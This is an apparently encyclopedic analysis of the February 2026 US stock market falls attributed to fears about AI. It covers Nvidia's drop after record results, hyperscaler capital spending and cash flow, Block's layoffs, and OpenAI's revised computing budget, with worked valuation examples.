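# Fear of AI in financial markets and the economy, February 2026

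## The February 2026 market falls and how they were reported

In February 2026 the share prices of many US technology, software and financial companies fell while investors worried about artificial intelligence (AI). Some investors doubted that technology companies would earn back what they were spending on AI chips and data centers. Others expected AI to work so well that it would take customers from existing companies and jobs from office workers. Reporters often mentioned both worries in the same report on a day's trading, along with inflation, tariffs and a possible war between the United States and Iran.

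*The Economy Is Lurching Downward as Fear of AI Spreads*, a short article by Victor Tangermann for the technology news site Futurism, summarized much of this. It is based on six factual claims about Nvidia's shares, the three main US stock indexes, layoffs at the payments company Block, producer prices, a chip deal between Meta and AMD, and OpenAI's spending plan. Tangermann cited Bloomberg for Nvidia's fall, and CNBC for the Block layoffs and a quotation about inflation. The OpenAI figure also came from CNBC, which Futurism had credited in an earlier article on OpenAI.

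Judging by its wording, the article was written on Friday, February 27, 2026. Tangermann described the market's state "by Friday", put Block's announcement "on Thursday", and wrote that two of the indexes were still "on pace" for their worst month since March 2025. He would only have written "on pace" before the month's final trading session closed.

### The six claims and the terms behind them

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use, and it was then the world's most valuable company. Tangermann reported that the company's fourth-quarter revenue had grown 73% but its shares had dropped more than 5% in a day, their largest one-day fall since mid-April. He called this "a baffling reaction to a financial slam dunk" and took it as a sign of doubt about the data center boom. A share is a small part of the ownership of a company, and buyers pay for what they expect the company to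 earn in future years, so its price can fall despite record results. Because a company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, a 5% fall in the share price takes $200 billion off the value of a $4 trillion company.

On the wider market, Tangermann wrote that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite had all "lurched down" on Friday and were "in the red for February". These are stock indexes, averages of many share prices that investors use as a quick gauge of the market. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, and the Nasdaq Composite covers nearly all the companies on the Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology. Both weight each company by its market value. If an index held one company worth $900 billion and another worth $100 billion, and the larger fell 5% while the smaller rose 5%, the index would drop 4%. The Dow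 covers only 30 companies and weights them by share price, so a $500 share counts for ten times as much as a $50 share, regardless of company size.

The market's fall on February 26, when Nvidia fell, resembled the two-company example. CommBank's *Nvidia recoil drags Wall Street lower* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 0.5% and the Nasdaq 1.2%, even though most Wall Street stocks rose and the Dow gained 17 points. During that session, Nvidia alone accounted for more than half of the S&P 500's drop, according to The Journal's *Nvidia's drop drags the US market down even as most stocks rise*.

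The Dow was down 715 points early on Friday afternoon, which left all three indexes down for February, according to Kumar's *US midday market brief* (2026). By the close the Dow had regained nearly 200 of those points, and LPL Research's *Weekly Market Performance* (2026) lists it as little changed for the month. Tangermann was probably using the midday numbers.

His third claim was about Block, the company behind Cash App and Square, which Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey runs. Block had announced that it was laying off nearly half its workforce, citing advances in AI. Tangermann linked the layoffs to a fear that automation "could soon send employment numbers off a cliff". He also noted that Block's shares had shot up on the news. Block cut more than 4,000 of its just over 10,000 jobs, and its shares gained 16.8%, according to the Associated Press (AP) in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. stocks sink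 and oil prices rise* (2026).

The claim about inflation was unrelated to AI, though Tangermann wrote that it was "compounding the situation". He reported that the producer price index, which tracks the prices domestic producers get for what they sell, had risen far more than expected in January. Kiplinger's *Dow Dives 521 Points as Goldman, AmEx Slide* gives the official figures as 0.5% on the month and 2.9% on the year. Economists had expected 1.6% for the year, according to the AP report that BNN Bloomberg carried. Such numbers affect share prices because high inflation gives the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reason to delay cutting interest rates, and lower rates tend to lift the prices of shares and other investments. Stephen Kolano, chief investment officer at Integrated Partners, told CNBC that "inflation isn't solved yet" and that this left the direction of policy uncertain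 for the rest of the year.

As evidence that technology companies were carrying on as usual, Tangermann cited an agreement earlier that week between Meta, the owner of Facebook, and AMD, a rival of Nvidia, which he valued at $60 billion. Khaleej Times' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026) describes up to $60 billion of AI chips over five years, with deliveries starting in the second half of 2026. The order is for six gigawatts of chips, measured by the electric power they draw. Chapman's *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (2026) gives a higher value for the same agreement, and both reports mention an option for Meta to buy as much as 10% of AMD.

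These chip purchases are capital expenditure, or capex, which is money a company spends on equipment and buildings it will use for years. In 2026 the largest AI-related capex came from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest data centers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Much of their spending becomes revenue for Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers, so doubts about a hyperscaler's budget can move a chipmaker's shares. Investors also watch free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capex. A company that generates $100 billion in cash from its operations and spends $80 billion on data centers has $20 billion of free cash flow. If it raises the data center budget to $130 billion, it has to cover the extra $30 billion by borrowing, selling new shares or using savings.

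Tangermann ended with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It had recently cut a $1.4 trillion spending plan by more than half, he wrote, and "the cracks are starting to show". *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion* (Mathew, 2026) dates CNBC's report of the change to February 20. OpenAI was telling investors that it now expected to spend roughly $600 billion on computing power through 2030, about 57% less than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said before. The company's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, and it burned through $8 billion of cash that year, according to figures Futurism took from CNBC. Mathew saw the change as a move toward "more grounded financial planning", while Futurism had presented it as an attempt to calm uneasy investors by a company that "may be in way over its head".

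### The sequence of events

Tangermann linked at the end of his article to an older Futurism piece, *Investors Concerned AI Bubble Is Finally Popping*, about a sell-off in the first week of February. The falls had begun weeks before Nvidia's results.

- January 28 onward: the big technology companies reported their quarterly results and their spending plans for the year. Microsoft's shares then had their biggest one-day loss since the pandemic.
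- February 6: Amazon's shares fell 9% in morning trading, as Futurism reported, after the company said it would spend $200 billion in 2026.
- Early and mid-February: investors sold software companies that they thought AI might undercut. The selling spread to industries as far apart as trucking logistics and legal services.
- February 12: the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, its second-worst day since Thanksgiving, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. AppLovin, a software company, lost 19.7% on the day even though its profit had beaten analysts' forecasts.
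- February 20: CNBC reported OpenAI's lower spending target.
- February 22: CitriniResearch (2026), in *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published a fictional memo from June 2028 about an economic crisis that AI had caused, and labeled it "a scenario, not a prediction". The memo is better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", or the Citrini scenario.
- February 23: the Dow fell by more than 800 points, or 1.66%, and software shares did especially badly, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *The week the AI scare turned real*, recounted.
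- February 24: Meta and AMD announced their chip agreement.
- February 25: Nvidia published its results.
- February 26: Nvidia's shares fell more than 5%, and Block announced its layoffs.
- February 27: all three indexes fell on the month's last trading day. Nvidia lost another 4.2%.

The closing levels for three of these days are below, with each day's change in brackets.

| | February 12 | February 26 | February 27 |
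|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 6,832.76 (−1.6%) | 6,908.86 (−0.5%) | 6,878.88 (−0.4%) |
| Dow | 49,451.98 (−1.3%) | 49,499.20 (+0.03%) | 48,977.92 (−1.1%) |
| Nasdaq Composite | 22,597.15 (−2.0%) | 22,878.38 (−1.2%) | 22,668.21 (−0.9%) |

Headlines tend to report the Dow's moves in points, which can sound alarming. Friday's fall of 521 points was about 1% of the index.

The month's falls were interspersed with recoveries. The S&P 500 closed about 0.7% higher on February 27 than on February 12, and the Nasdaq was also slightly higher, while the Dow was about 1% lower. In the last week of the month, the S&P 500 was level through Thursday's close despite Monday's drop and Nvidia's slide on Thursday, according to LPL Research.

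### How reporters explained the last day

Most reporters named AI as the first cause of the February 27 fall, but few named it as the only one. The AP report carried by BNN Bloomberg opens with investors selling companies that "could become losers" from AI, then turns to the inflation report and to oil prices, which had climbed because of tension with Iran. Apollo Global Management fell 8.6% and Blue Owl Capital fell 6%. Both are investment firms, and Blue Owl in particular had lent to software companies, which might not be able to repay if they lost business to AI. The AP also described investors selling software companies for fear of competition from AI, and chipmakers because companies like Amazon and Alphabet might not make back the billions they were investing in it.

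Reuters gave more reasons for the fall. In *S&P 500, Nasdaq on track for biggest monthly drop in a year*, Mathur and Chauhan (2026) led with "AI anxiety" and the uncertain payoff from big technology companies' spending. They also mentioned high share valuations, a new 10% global tariff, and a decision by the Swiss bank UBS to cut its recommended holding of US shares to "neutral". Financial companies as a group fell 2.1%, more than technology companies did. Kiplinger tied this fall to AI worries that Block's layoffs had stirred up, while for the investment bank Jefferies, Mathur and Chauhan pointed to possible losses from the collapse of a British mortgage lender. Money was moving within the market as well as out of it, and makers of everyday consumer goods, utilities and health care companies each gained more than 1% as groups.

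### Three fears and a rebuttal

"Fear of AI" was shorthand for at least three beliefs. The spending fear is that companies will not earn back what they spend on AI chips and data centers, which is what people usually mean by an "AI bubble". The business disruption fear is that AI products will take customers or profit margins away from existing companies, especially software firms. The jobs fear is that AI will replace many office workers, whose lost pay will reduce spending across the economy. In replies to the Citrini scenario that Lichtenberg collected, economists at Citadel Securities and Bank of America argued that investors were reacting to a story that neither the data nor economic theory supported.

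## Why Nvidia's shares fell after record results

After the market closed on Wednesday, February 25, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended on January 25, up 73% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter. Sales to data centers made up $62.3 billion of that. Net income nearly doubled to $43.0 billion. About $5.5 billion of the pre-tax profit came from gains on shares that Nvidia held in other companies, including Intel, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*.

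Nvidia forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 2%, assuming no sales of data center processors to China. Analysts had expected $72.60 billion on average, according to *Nvidia shares fall as investors fret over returns, look past strong results* (Singh 2026, Reuters). Even the bottom of Nvidia's range, about $76.4 billion, was well above their estimate. The forecast also implied that year-over-year growth would speed up to about 77%, since revenue in the same quarter a year earlier was $44.1 billion.

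According to Gerut's *What AI bubble?* (2026), investors had been watching for a slip in Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, but it rose from 73.4% to 75.0%. Gaming and automotive sales fell short of analysts' estimates, according to Wallstreetcn's *Concerns about AI bubble intensify!* (2026), but together they made up only about 6% of revenue.

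### The size of the fall

The shares had closed at a three-month high on Wednesday, before the results. They rose more than 2% in early after-hours trading but quickly lost most of that gain, Gerut reported. On Thursday they fell as low as $184.58 and closed at about $184.90, down 5.5%. The drop cut Nvidia's market value by $259 billion and erased the shares' gains for 2026. By midday Friday they had fallen another 4.16%, Mathur and Chauhan reported, bringing the two-day loss to more than 9%.

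News reports disagreed about how long it had been since a fall this large, because they measured different things:

- By closing price, it was the largest one-day percentage fall since April 16, 2025, according to Dow Jones' *Nvidia Stock Falls Again. Why It's Still Under Pressure* (2026). Tangermann's "mid-April" in Futurism matches this count.
- By the lowest price during the session, it was the largest since November 25, according to Wallstreetcn. The shares must have recovered some ground before the close that November day, or the closing count would start there too.
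- In dollars, it was the largest loss of market value since March 3, 2025, as Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia's Market Cap Posts Biggest Drop Since March 2025* reports. The April fall was bigger in percentage terms, but Nvidia was worth less then.

The $259 billion was also the seventh-largest one-day loss for any US company. Four of the six larger losses were Nvidia's, according to Osipov, who wrote about the fall for the investment site Oninvest. When a company is worth more than $4 trillion, an ordinary percentage fall can set a dollar record, so the percentage better shows how much investors changed their minds.

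### How good news can lower a price

Share prices depend on profits many years ahead, so a company's shares can fall even when its results beat every forecast, if investors also come to expect its growth to end sooner. The following numbers illustrate this and are not a valuation of Nvidia.

Suppose investors expect a firm to earn 100 this year, and expect its earnings to grow 40% a year for the next three years and then stay flat forever. The firm will pay all its future earnings to its owners. Investors discount future money at 10% a year, so 110 due in a year is worth 100 to them today. The firm then reports earnings of 105, 5% more than expected, but investors now believe the growth will last two years instead of three.

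| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Current earnings | 100 | 105 |
| Earnings in year 1 | 140 | 147 |
| Earnings in year 2 | 196 | 205.8 |
| Earnings in year 3 and every later year | 274.4 | 205.8 |
| Value today | about 2,557 | about 2,005 |

Most of the value comes from the flat years at the end. Before the report, earnings of 274.4 a year from year 4 onward are worth 2,744 at the end of year 3 (274.4 divided by 0.10), or about 2,062 today. The first three years add only about 495. Even with the better result, losing one year of growth lowers every later year's earnings by a quarter and the firm's value by 22%. Current earnings would have had to beat expectations by about 34%, instead of 5%, to make up for the lost year.

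For months, investors had been paying less for each dollar of Nvidia's expected profit, as they would if they thought the profits were less likely to last. Singh reported that the shares traded at 24.5 times forecast earnings on February 26, down from 34.6 times on October 29, when the company first reached a market value of $5 trillion. Its market value had fallen by roughly a tenth over that time, so the earnings forecasts must have risen by more than a quarter. AMD, a much smaller rival, traded at 28.8 times forecast earnings.

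### Expectations had already risen

Nguyen pointed out in *Why Nvidia's stock is falling despite a historic earnings beat*, for MarketWatch, that investors may have seen the strong quarter coming, because Nvidia's largest customers had raised their capex plans a few weeks earlier. Investors had also come to expect Nvidia to beat its own forecasts. It had forecast revenue of $65.0 billion for the quarter and delivered about $3 billion more. Joshua Mahony, an analyst at Scope Markets, told Dow Jones that with companies that beat expectations so consistently, it was hard to know "exactly what they have to do to impress the markets".

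This explains why the shares didn't rise, but it explains the 5.5% fall less convincingly, because investors who had bought shares expecting a good quarter had no new reason to sell when they got one.

High expectations explain the fall better if investors were expecting more than the published average forecast, and there is some evidence that they were. A few analysts had forecast revenue close to $80 billion for the next quarter, according to Wallstreetcn, which is just above the top of Nvidia's range. Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein mentioned a view among investment funds that Nvidia might earn $12 or more per share in the next calendar year, compared with the analysts' consensus of about $10. Rasgon found the funds' view "very plausible" and wasn't sure what else investors wanted to hear. But a fund that already expected $12 would have found little in the results to raise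 its estimate.

### Whether customers could keep spending

The most common explanation was fear that Nvidia's customers would eventually cut their spending. BNN Bloomberg's *The worst day for Nvidia's stock since last spring drags Wall Street* (2026) describes this fear as growing. Semafor's *Nvidia stock falls despite strong earnings* (2026) gives the same reason and also mentions uncertainty about whether the Chinese government would let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

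The worry is greater because Nvidia depends on so few buyers. Oreskovic (2026), in *Wall Street's beef with Nvidia's blowout earnings*, wrote that more than half of its revenue came from five hyperscalers, and asked when their spending would have to slow. That slightly overstates the share, because Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, put hyperscalers at slightly over half of *data center* revenue, which is a little under half of the total. Sales to other data center customers were growing faster.

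On the earnings call, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the worry by arguing that customers' cash flow would grow. AI companies sell the output of their models, Huang said, and they need more chips to produce more of it, so "compute is revenues". Customers had not yet earned that money, however, and Huang had an obvious interest in their spending it on chips.

Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley was also fairly relaxed. He accepted that the hyperscalers' free cash flow was "under significant pressure", but said they were asking for more computing power. He also said demand was shifting toward inference (running finished models for users), which is where the revenue comes from. He counted this as about the fifth time in three years that investors had worried about a slowdown while growth was speeding up.

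Joshua Buchalter of the investment bank TD Cowen thought share prices were inconsistent. Investors were pricing software companies as if AI would ruin them, and Nvidia as if demand for its hardware would soon drop. But if AI replaces a large part of the software industry, somebody has to buy the chips it runs on. The two prices could still make sense together if investors were unsure which outcome to expect and wanted a discount on both.

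### Competition from other chips

Customers could also keep spending but buy less from Nvidia. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at eMarketer, told Reuters that companies like Meta were diversifying toward AMD and that the large cloud companies were investing more in their own chips. Meta had made an agreement with AMD two days before Nvidia's shares fell. Analysts at the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown said shareholders were unsure that Nvidia would stay dominant as more of the work moved from training models to running them (inference). Hardika Singh of Fundstrat, a research firm, told Bloomberg that Nvidia had failed to calm fears that its "moat", or protection from competitors, was narrowing.

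Meta was still buying from Nvidia, though. Earlier in February Nvidia had announced its own agreement to supply Meta with "millions" of processors over several years. Nvidia was also spending heavily to defend its position in inference, where Hargreaves Lansdown saw the threat. In the reported quarter it had paid $13 billion in connection with Groq, whose inference technology it licensed.

### Supply commitments

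Nvidia doesn't make its own chips, so it orders parts and factory capacity from suppliers, often long in advance. Gerut reported that Nvidia's supply-related commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in a single quarter. Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short* for predicting the US mortgage collapse, highlighted the increase in a post on Thursday. Barchart's *This is not business as usual this is risk* reports that he compared the new total with $16.1 billion a year earlier and saw a similarity to the network equipment maker Cisco shortly before the dot-com crash.

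The commitments had grown much faster than the business. In the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia spent $10.6 billion on making the products it sold, and its commitments of $16.1 billion equaled about one and a half quarters of those costs. A year later, the costs were $17.0 billion and the commitments were $95.2 billion, or more than five and a half quarters of costs. This measure is rough because the commitments also cover capacity and products that Nvidia hasn't launched yet.

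Nvidia risks still having to pay its suppliers if demand falls. Its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* warns that the company may place orders it can't cancel, and gives a small example of what can happen. When the US government began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, demand for the chip fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it no longer needed.

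Kress presented the same $95.2 billion as good news, because during a shortage of memory chips Nvidia had secured enough supply for shipments into 2027. Buchalter thought the company had probably locked in its memory prices before the shortage. The commitments are prudent only if demand holds up in 2027, so this explanation partly restates the fear about customers' spending.

### Cash for AI companies instead of shareholders

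Singh's report for Reuters led with a different complaint, that Nvidia was putting its cash into other AI businesses with unclear payoffs instead of returning it to shareholders. On the call, an analyst asked whether shareholders would get some of the roughly $100 billion in cash Nvidia was likely to generate that year. Kress replied that the company wanted to keep investing in AI.

Nvidia's accounts support the complaint, at least for that quarter. The company returned $4.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks (purchases of its own shares), about 12% of its $34.9 billion free cash flow. In the same quarter a year earlier, it returned about 52%. It also spent $12.8 billion on stakes in private companies, on top of the Groq payment.

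Over the full year, Nvidia put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds. Its annual report says these included makers of AI models that buy its products. Critics call this circular trading, because a startup that spends Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips adds to revenue without adding any outside demand. The direct effect can't have been very large, since even if all $17.5 billion had come back as chip orders, it would have made up about 8% of the year's revenue. The investments may also have helped startups raise more money elsewhere, which is much harder to measure. Tom Graff, chief investment officer at Facet, also mentioned concern about a deal with OpenAI that Nvidia had announced in September but not yet concluded.

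In its next quarterly release, Nvidia (2026) reported returning a record of about $20 billion to shareholders and said that its board had approved another $80 billion of buybacks on May 18.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The analysts inferred the sellers' motives from Nvidia's share price. Other companies' share prices provide a partial check, because each explanation has different implications for those prices.

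Competition may well have worried investors, but it doesn't look like the main reason they sold Nvidia on Thursday. If it had been, AMD should have gained, along with Broadcom, which helps cloud companies design their own chips. Instead, AMD was down that morning, and Broadcom lost more than 5% on the day.

Lam Research and Applied Materials, which make machines for chip factories, both fell more than 5% on Thursday, as did Western Digital, which makes storage drives. Nvidia's supply commitments and use of cash are problems for its own shareholders in particular, and give no obvious reason to sell these other companies. But like Nvidia, they depend on spending on chips and data centers, so their falls fit the fear about customers' budgets better than any complaint about how Nvidia runs its business.

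The price moves could also have come simply from investors closing earlier bets. Many had done well by owning chip shares and betting against software shares. If some closed both bets at once, chip shares would fall and software shares would rise, even if nobody had learned anything new about demand. Software shares did rise on Thursday. Osipov reports a 1% gain for a fund that tracks them, and BNN Bloomberg reports 2.1% for a similar fund. It's impossible to tell from share prices alone whether investors were closing these bets or had lost faith in AI spending, and both could have happened on the same day.

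Friday's fall is harder still to interpret, because the inflation report and the news of Block's layoffs had come out by then and the whole market was down. Trading Economics' *US Stocks Close the Week in the Red* attributes Nvidia's second drop to growing doubt about AI capex. CoreWeave, which rents out data centers full of Nvidia's chips, fell 18.6% that day after a disappointing forecast. But Dell, which builds servers around such chips, rose 21.8% on record demand for those servers. Dell's rise suggests that investors had not given up on AI spending, although Dell had also announced a very large buyback, which some of Nvidia's shareholders had been asking Nvidia to do.

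## The fear that AI spending would not pay back

Investors had been worrying about Nvidia's customers since late January, when they began announcing their 2026 budgets. Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet planned between $175 billion and $185 billion, roughly double the $91.4 billion it spent in 2025. Meta planned about $125 billion, according to Neowin's *Amazon shares slide 11% after hours on massive $200B capex plan*. In *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, expected these three companies and Microsoft to spend a total of $650 billion, up nearly 60% from $410 billion in 2025.

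Other estimates that month ranged from just over $600 billion to nearly $770 billion, partly because some analysts counted Oracle as a fifth hyperscaler.

### The fall in the spenders' own shares

Microsoft and Meta reported their results first, on January 28. By mid-February, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet had together lost nearly $1.5 trillion of market value, according to *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon had each fallen more than 16% since January 28, and Amazon was on its longest losing streak in about 20 years. Alphabet was 11% below a recent peak, and Meta had dropped 13% since rallying after its results.

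Investors didn't always punish spending. Meta also announced more capex than investors had expected, but its shares rose at first because its revenue was growing strongly. Jensen attributes Microsoft's trouble to a small disappointment in the parts of its business most exposed to AI. Amazon is the clearest example of the spending fear. Analysts had expected it to spend $146 billion, according to Neowin, or $160 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. When the company gave the $200 billion figure, its shares fell nearly 11% in after-hours trading.

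The $1.5 trillion loss is also too large for one year's budgets to explain. Even if investors had decided that all $650 billion would be wasted, that would account for less than half of it. They must also have expected more years of heavy spending, or worried about something else, such as AI's effect on the companies' existing products.

Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at Ameriprise, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors had been comfortable with the spending as long as it paid off at some point. "Now they want to know more immediately when the payback will come," he said.

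### From cash to equipment

Most of the people who voiced this fear worked at banks and investment firms. They tended to base their argument on the companies' cash flow, without doubting that AI worked. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, chief investment officer for the Americas at UBS Wealth Management, wrote that capital spending would consume almost 100% of the hyperscalers' cash flow from operations in 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 40%. That would leave almost nothing for dividends, buybacks or acquisitions, and Hoffmann-Burchardi noted that the companies were increasingly funding the spending with debt or new shares.

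Cingari (2026) reported in *AI Overdrive* that Ben Snider and Ryan Hammond, analysts at Goldman Sachs, got a similar result from Wall Street's average forecasts. They put capex at $667 billion, or about 92% of operating cash flow, a higher share than in the dot-com boom. Shareholders were already getting less, as the share of cash flow that the hyperscalers spent on buybacks had fallen from about 43% at the start of 2023 to 16%.

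Goldman's figures imply operating cash flow of about $725 billion, which would leave the group with less than $60 billion after capex. *UBS lifts forecast for big tech bond sales this year* (Raitano, 2026) reports that UBS's credit analysts thought capex could approach $770 billion. At that level, the hyperscalers' capex would exceed their operating cash flow, although the two banks may not have counted the same companies.

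Julian Emanuel and colleagues at the investment bank Evercore ISI told clients that negative free cash flow across the group would be a "red flag" for share prices, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Big Tech approaches 'red flag' moment*. The group had already set off their "yellow flag", because its expected free cash flow for the next 12 months had dropped below the lows of 2022. They thought Amazon's free cash flow would probably turn negative in 2026. It had fallen from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Amazon.com Inc Earnings Call*.

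Investors can reasonably pay less for such a company even if they think the spending will probably work. An investor named Hawtin compared $60 billion of cash flow today with "some cash flow in the future" (CNBC, quoted in Invezz, 2026). He said the second "creates uncertainty, and I should pay less for that".

### From equipment to lower profit

A company that buys a server for $100 pays the $100 at once but deducts it from profit over the years the server should last. This yearly deduction is called depreciation. If the server should last five years, profit is $20 lower each year. Heavy capex therefore cuts free cash flow immediately but profit gradually, and the deductions continue even if the company stops buying.

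Alphabet's depreciation rose 38% in 2025, to $21.1 billion, according to VectorShift. The company said that about 60% of its 2026 capital spending would go on servers and the rest on data centers and networking equipment, MarketBeat reported. If it spends $180 billion, the servers last five years, and everything else lasts 20, that year's purchases would add about $25 billion to annual depreciation, more than its total depreciation for 2025. Alphabet would need at least that much extra income each year to keep its profit from falling.

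### Debt and suppliers

Borrowing lets the companies keep spending when their own cash runs short. UBS's credit analysts expected hyperscalers to sell as much as $240 billion of bonds in 2026. Alphabet had just raised $31.5 billion, partly in sterling and Swiss francs. Emanuel's team wrote that the hyperscalers together now held more debt than cash. They had also signed data center leases that hadn't started and so weren't yet on their balance sheets. Gerut reported that Moody's, the credit rating agency, put these commitments at $662 billion for five companies including Oracle.

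Debt and leases make a bad investment more dangerous. If a company pays for an unused data center out of its own cash, its shareholders lose that money and the company carries on. If it borrowed or signed a lease, it also owes interest or rent for years, whether or not customers come. It may then need to raise money when its share price is low and lenders are nervous. Jensen pointed out that this happened in 2000, when falling share prices left companies with fewer ways to raise capital. He also wrote that the falls of early 2026 were about a tenth of the size needed to cause such trouble.

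The four companies themselves were not close to that point in February. Emanuel's team described their borrowing as healthy overall and below that of the median S&P 500 company. But Jensen had argued in a December 2025 letter that, although the big technology companies had mostly paid for the early buildout with their own money, exponential growth in capex would require more and more money from outside.

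Their suppliers were more exposed, because suppliers' sales grow only when customers' budgets grow. If the four companies spent $650 billion again in 2027, they would match their record, but the suppliers' combined sales to them, which had risen by nearly 60% in 2026, would stop growing. If a chipmaker's share price assumes years of growth, it could fall a long way even if no customer cut its budget. Snider and Hammond expected capex growth to start slowing in the second half of 2026. They thought this might lift the hyperscalers' shares, since investors could see when free cash flow would stop falling, but would slow the suppliers' revenue and earnings growth.

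### How much the equipment had to earn

A simple calculation gives a sense of the income that investors needed to see. Suppose the companies pay $650 billion for equipment that lasts five years and is then worthless, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The equipment has to bring in the same amount every year, as with the payments on a fixed-rate mortgage:

650 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ 171

It must therefore earn about $171 billion a year after running costs such as electricity and staff. In the first year, $65 billion of that is the investors' 10% return, and the other $106 billion repays part of the original outlay. The unpaid balance shrinks every year and reaches zero at the end of the fifth.

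The answer depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful.

| Useful life | Income needed each year | Depreciation each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $261 billion | $217 billion |
| 4 years | $205 billion | $163 billion |
| 5 years | $171 billion | $130 billion |
| 6 years | $149 billion | $108 billion |
| 8 years | $122 billion | $81 billion |
| 10 years | $106 billion | $65 billion |

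If new chips made the old ones uneconomic after three years instead of five, the equipment would have to earn about 50% more each year. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% a year would have a smaller effect, increasing the annual earnings needed over a five-year life to about $194 billion.

Some of the assumptions overstate how much the investment must earn each year. Buildings outlast chips, and if the whole group divided its spending as Alphabet did, with 60% going to assets that last five years and 40% to assets that last 20, the requirement would drop to about $133 billion. Amazon's $200 billion also covered robotics and satellites, so some of the money wasn't for AI. Other assumptions understate the requirement. If the equipment took a year to install before its five useful years began, it would have to earn about $189 billion a year.

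Income of $171 billion a year would cover only one year's purchases. If the companies spent $650 billion every year, by the fifth year they would own five years' worth of equipment and need about $857 billion a year to cover it all. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was less than 2% of that. The hyperscalers could earn much more than OpenAI because they rent computing power to thousands of companies and use AI to sell more advertising. But their income would have to grow very quickly to cover this spending, and in February only the beginning of that growth was visible.

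### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new target of about $600 billion looked like evidence that a major buyer of computing power was already cutting back. Futurism compared it with the earlier plan as if both ran through 2030, but the plan Altman originally described ran to late 2033. In November 2025 he wrote of "commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next 8 years", as quoted by Bort (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*.

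Spread evenly over eight years, $1.4 trillion is $175 billion a year, or $875 billion from 2026 to 2030. Compared with that, $600 billion is a cut of about 31%, rather than the 57% it would be if both numbers covered the same years. It may not have been a cut at all, because data centers take years to build and OpenAI would expect to pay more in the later years.

Other figures for OpenAI's spending show how much depends on the dates and on what is included.

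| Reported | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | eight years | commitments for data centers and computing |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | through 2030 | planned spending on computing power |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | through 2030 | cost of training and running AI |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | through 2030 | projected spending on computing power |
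| September 2026 | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | computing power and infrastructure |
| November 2026 | $614 billion | through 2030 | outside estimate of disclosed contracts |

The Information reported the $665 billion as part of an increase in OpenAI's forecasts. The $750 billion is from Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) took the September figure from a Financial Times report on a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July, and warned that the figure might include things the February target left out.

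Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, made the November estimate, which supports the idea that much of the $1.4 trillion was due after 2030. He expected annual spending under OpenAI's disclosed contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to *Bernstein: OpenAI's computing infrastructure spending may reach $614 billion by 2030* (Yang, 2026), a report in Chinese. His total through 2030 is close to the $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February, although the company had signed or changed some contracts in between.

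In February, OpenAI gave investors a number with an earlier end date and raised its revenue forecast. It now expected more than $280 billion in 2030, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). The article mentioned no canceled contracts. A few months earlier, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) had put the company's forecast at about $200 billion.

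OpenAI's cash forecasts gave investors reason to worry about payback. The company now expected to burn through $25 billion in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, up from earlier forecasts of $17 billion and $35 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Through 2030, it expected to burn about $111 billion more than it had forecast before. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had long-term contracts to supply OpenAI with computing power, so part of their own payback depended on a customer that would need outside funding for years.

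### UBS's downgrades and the mood at other banks

Two teams at UBS lowered their ratings of US shares in February for different reasons, but news reports on the month's falls can make the two downgrades look like a single decision.

Around February 10, Hoffmann-Burchardi's wealth management division cut the US information technology sector from "Attractive" to "Neutral". UBS's *Downgrading US information technology* says that capex growth would probably slow, the outlook for software companies was uncertain, and hardware makers' shares looked expensive. Of the four big spenders, only Microsoft is in this sector of the S&P 500, while Alphabet and Meta count as communication services companies and Amazon as a retailer. The capex argument was mostly a warning about suppliers, and UBS thought slower spending could improve investors' view of the big spenders. It kept its "Attractive" rating on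 AI as an investment theme. By March 2, UBS had also cut communication services to "Neutral", partly because capex was squeezing free cash flow.

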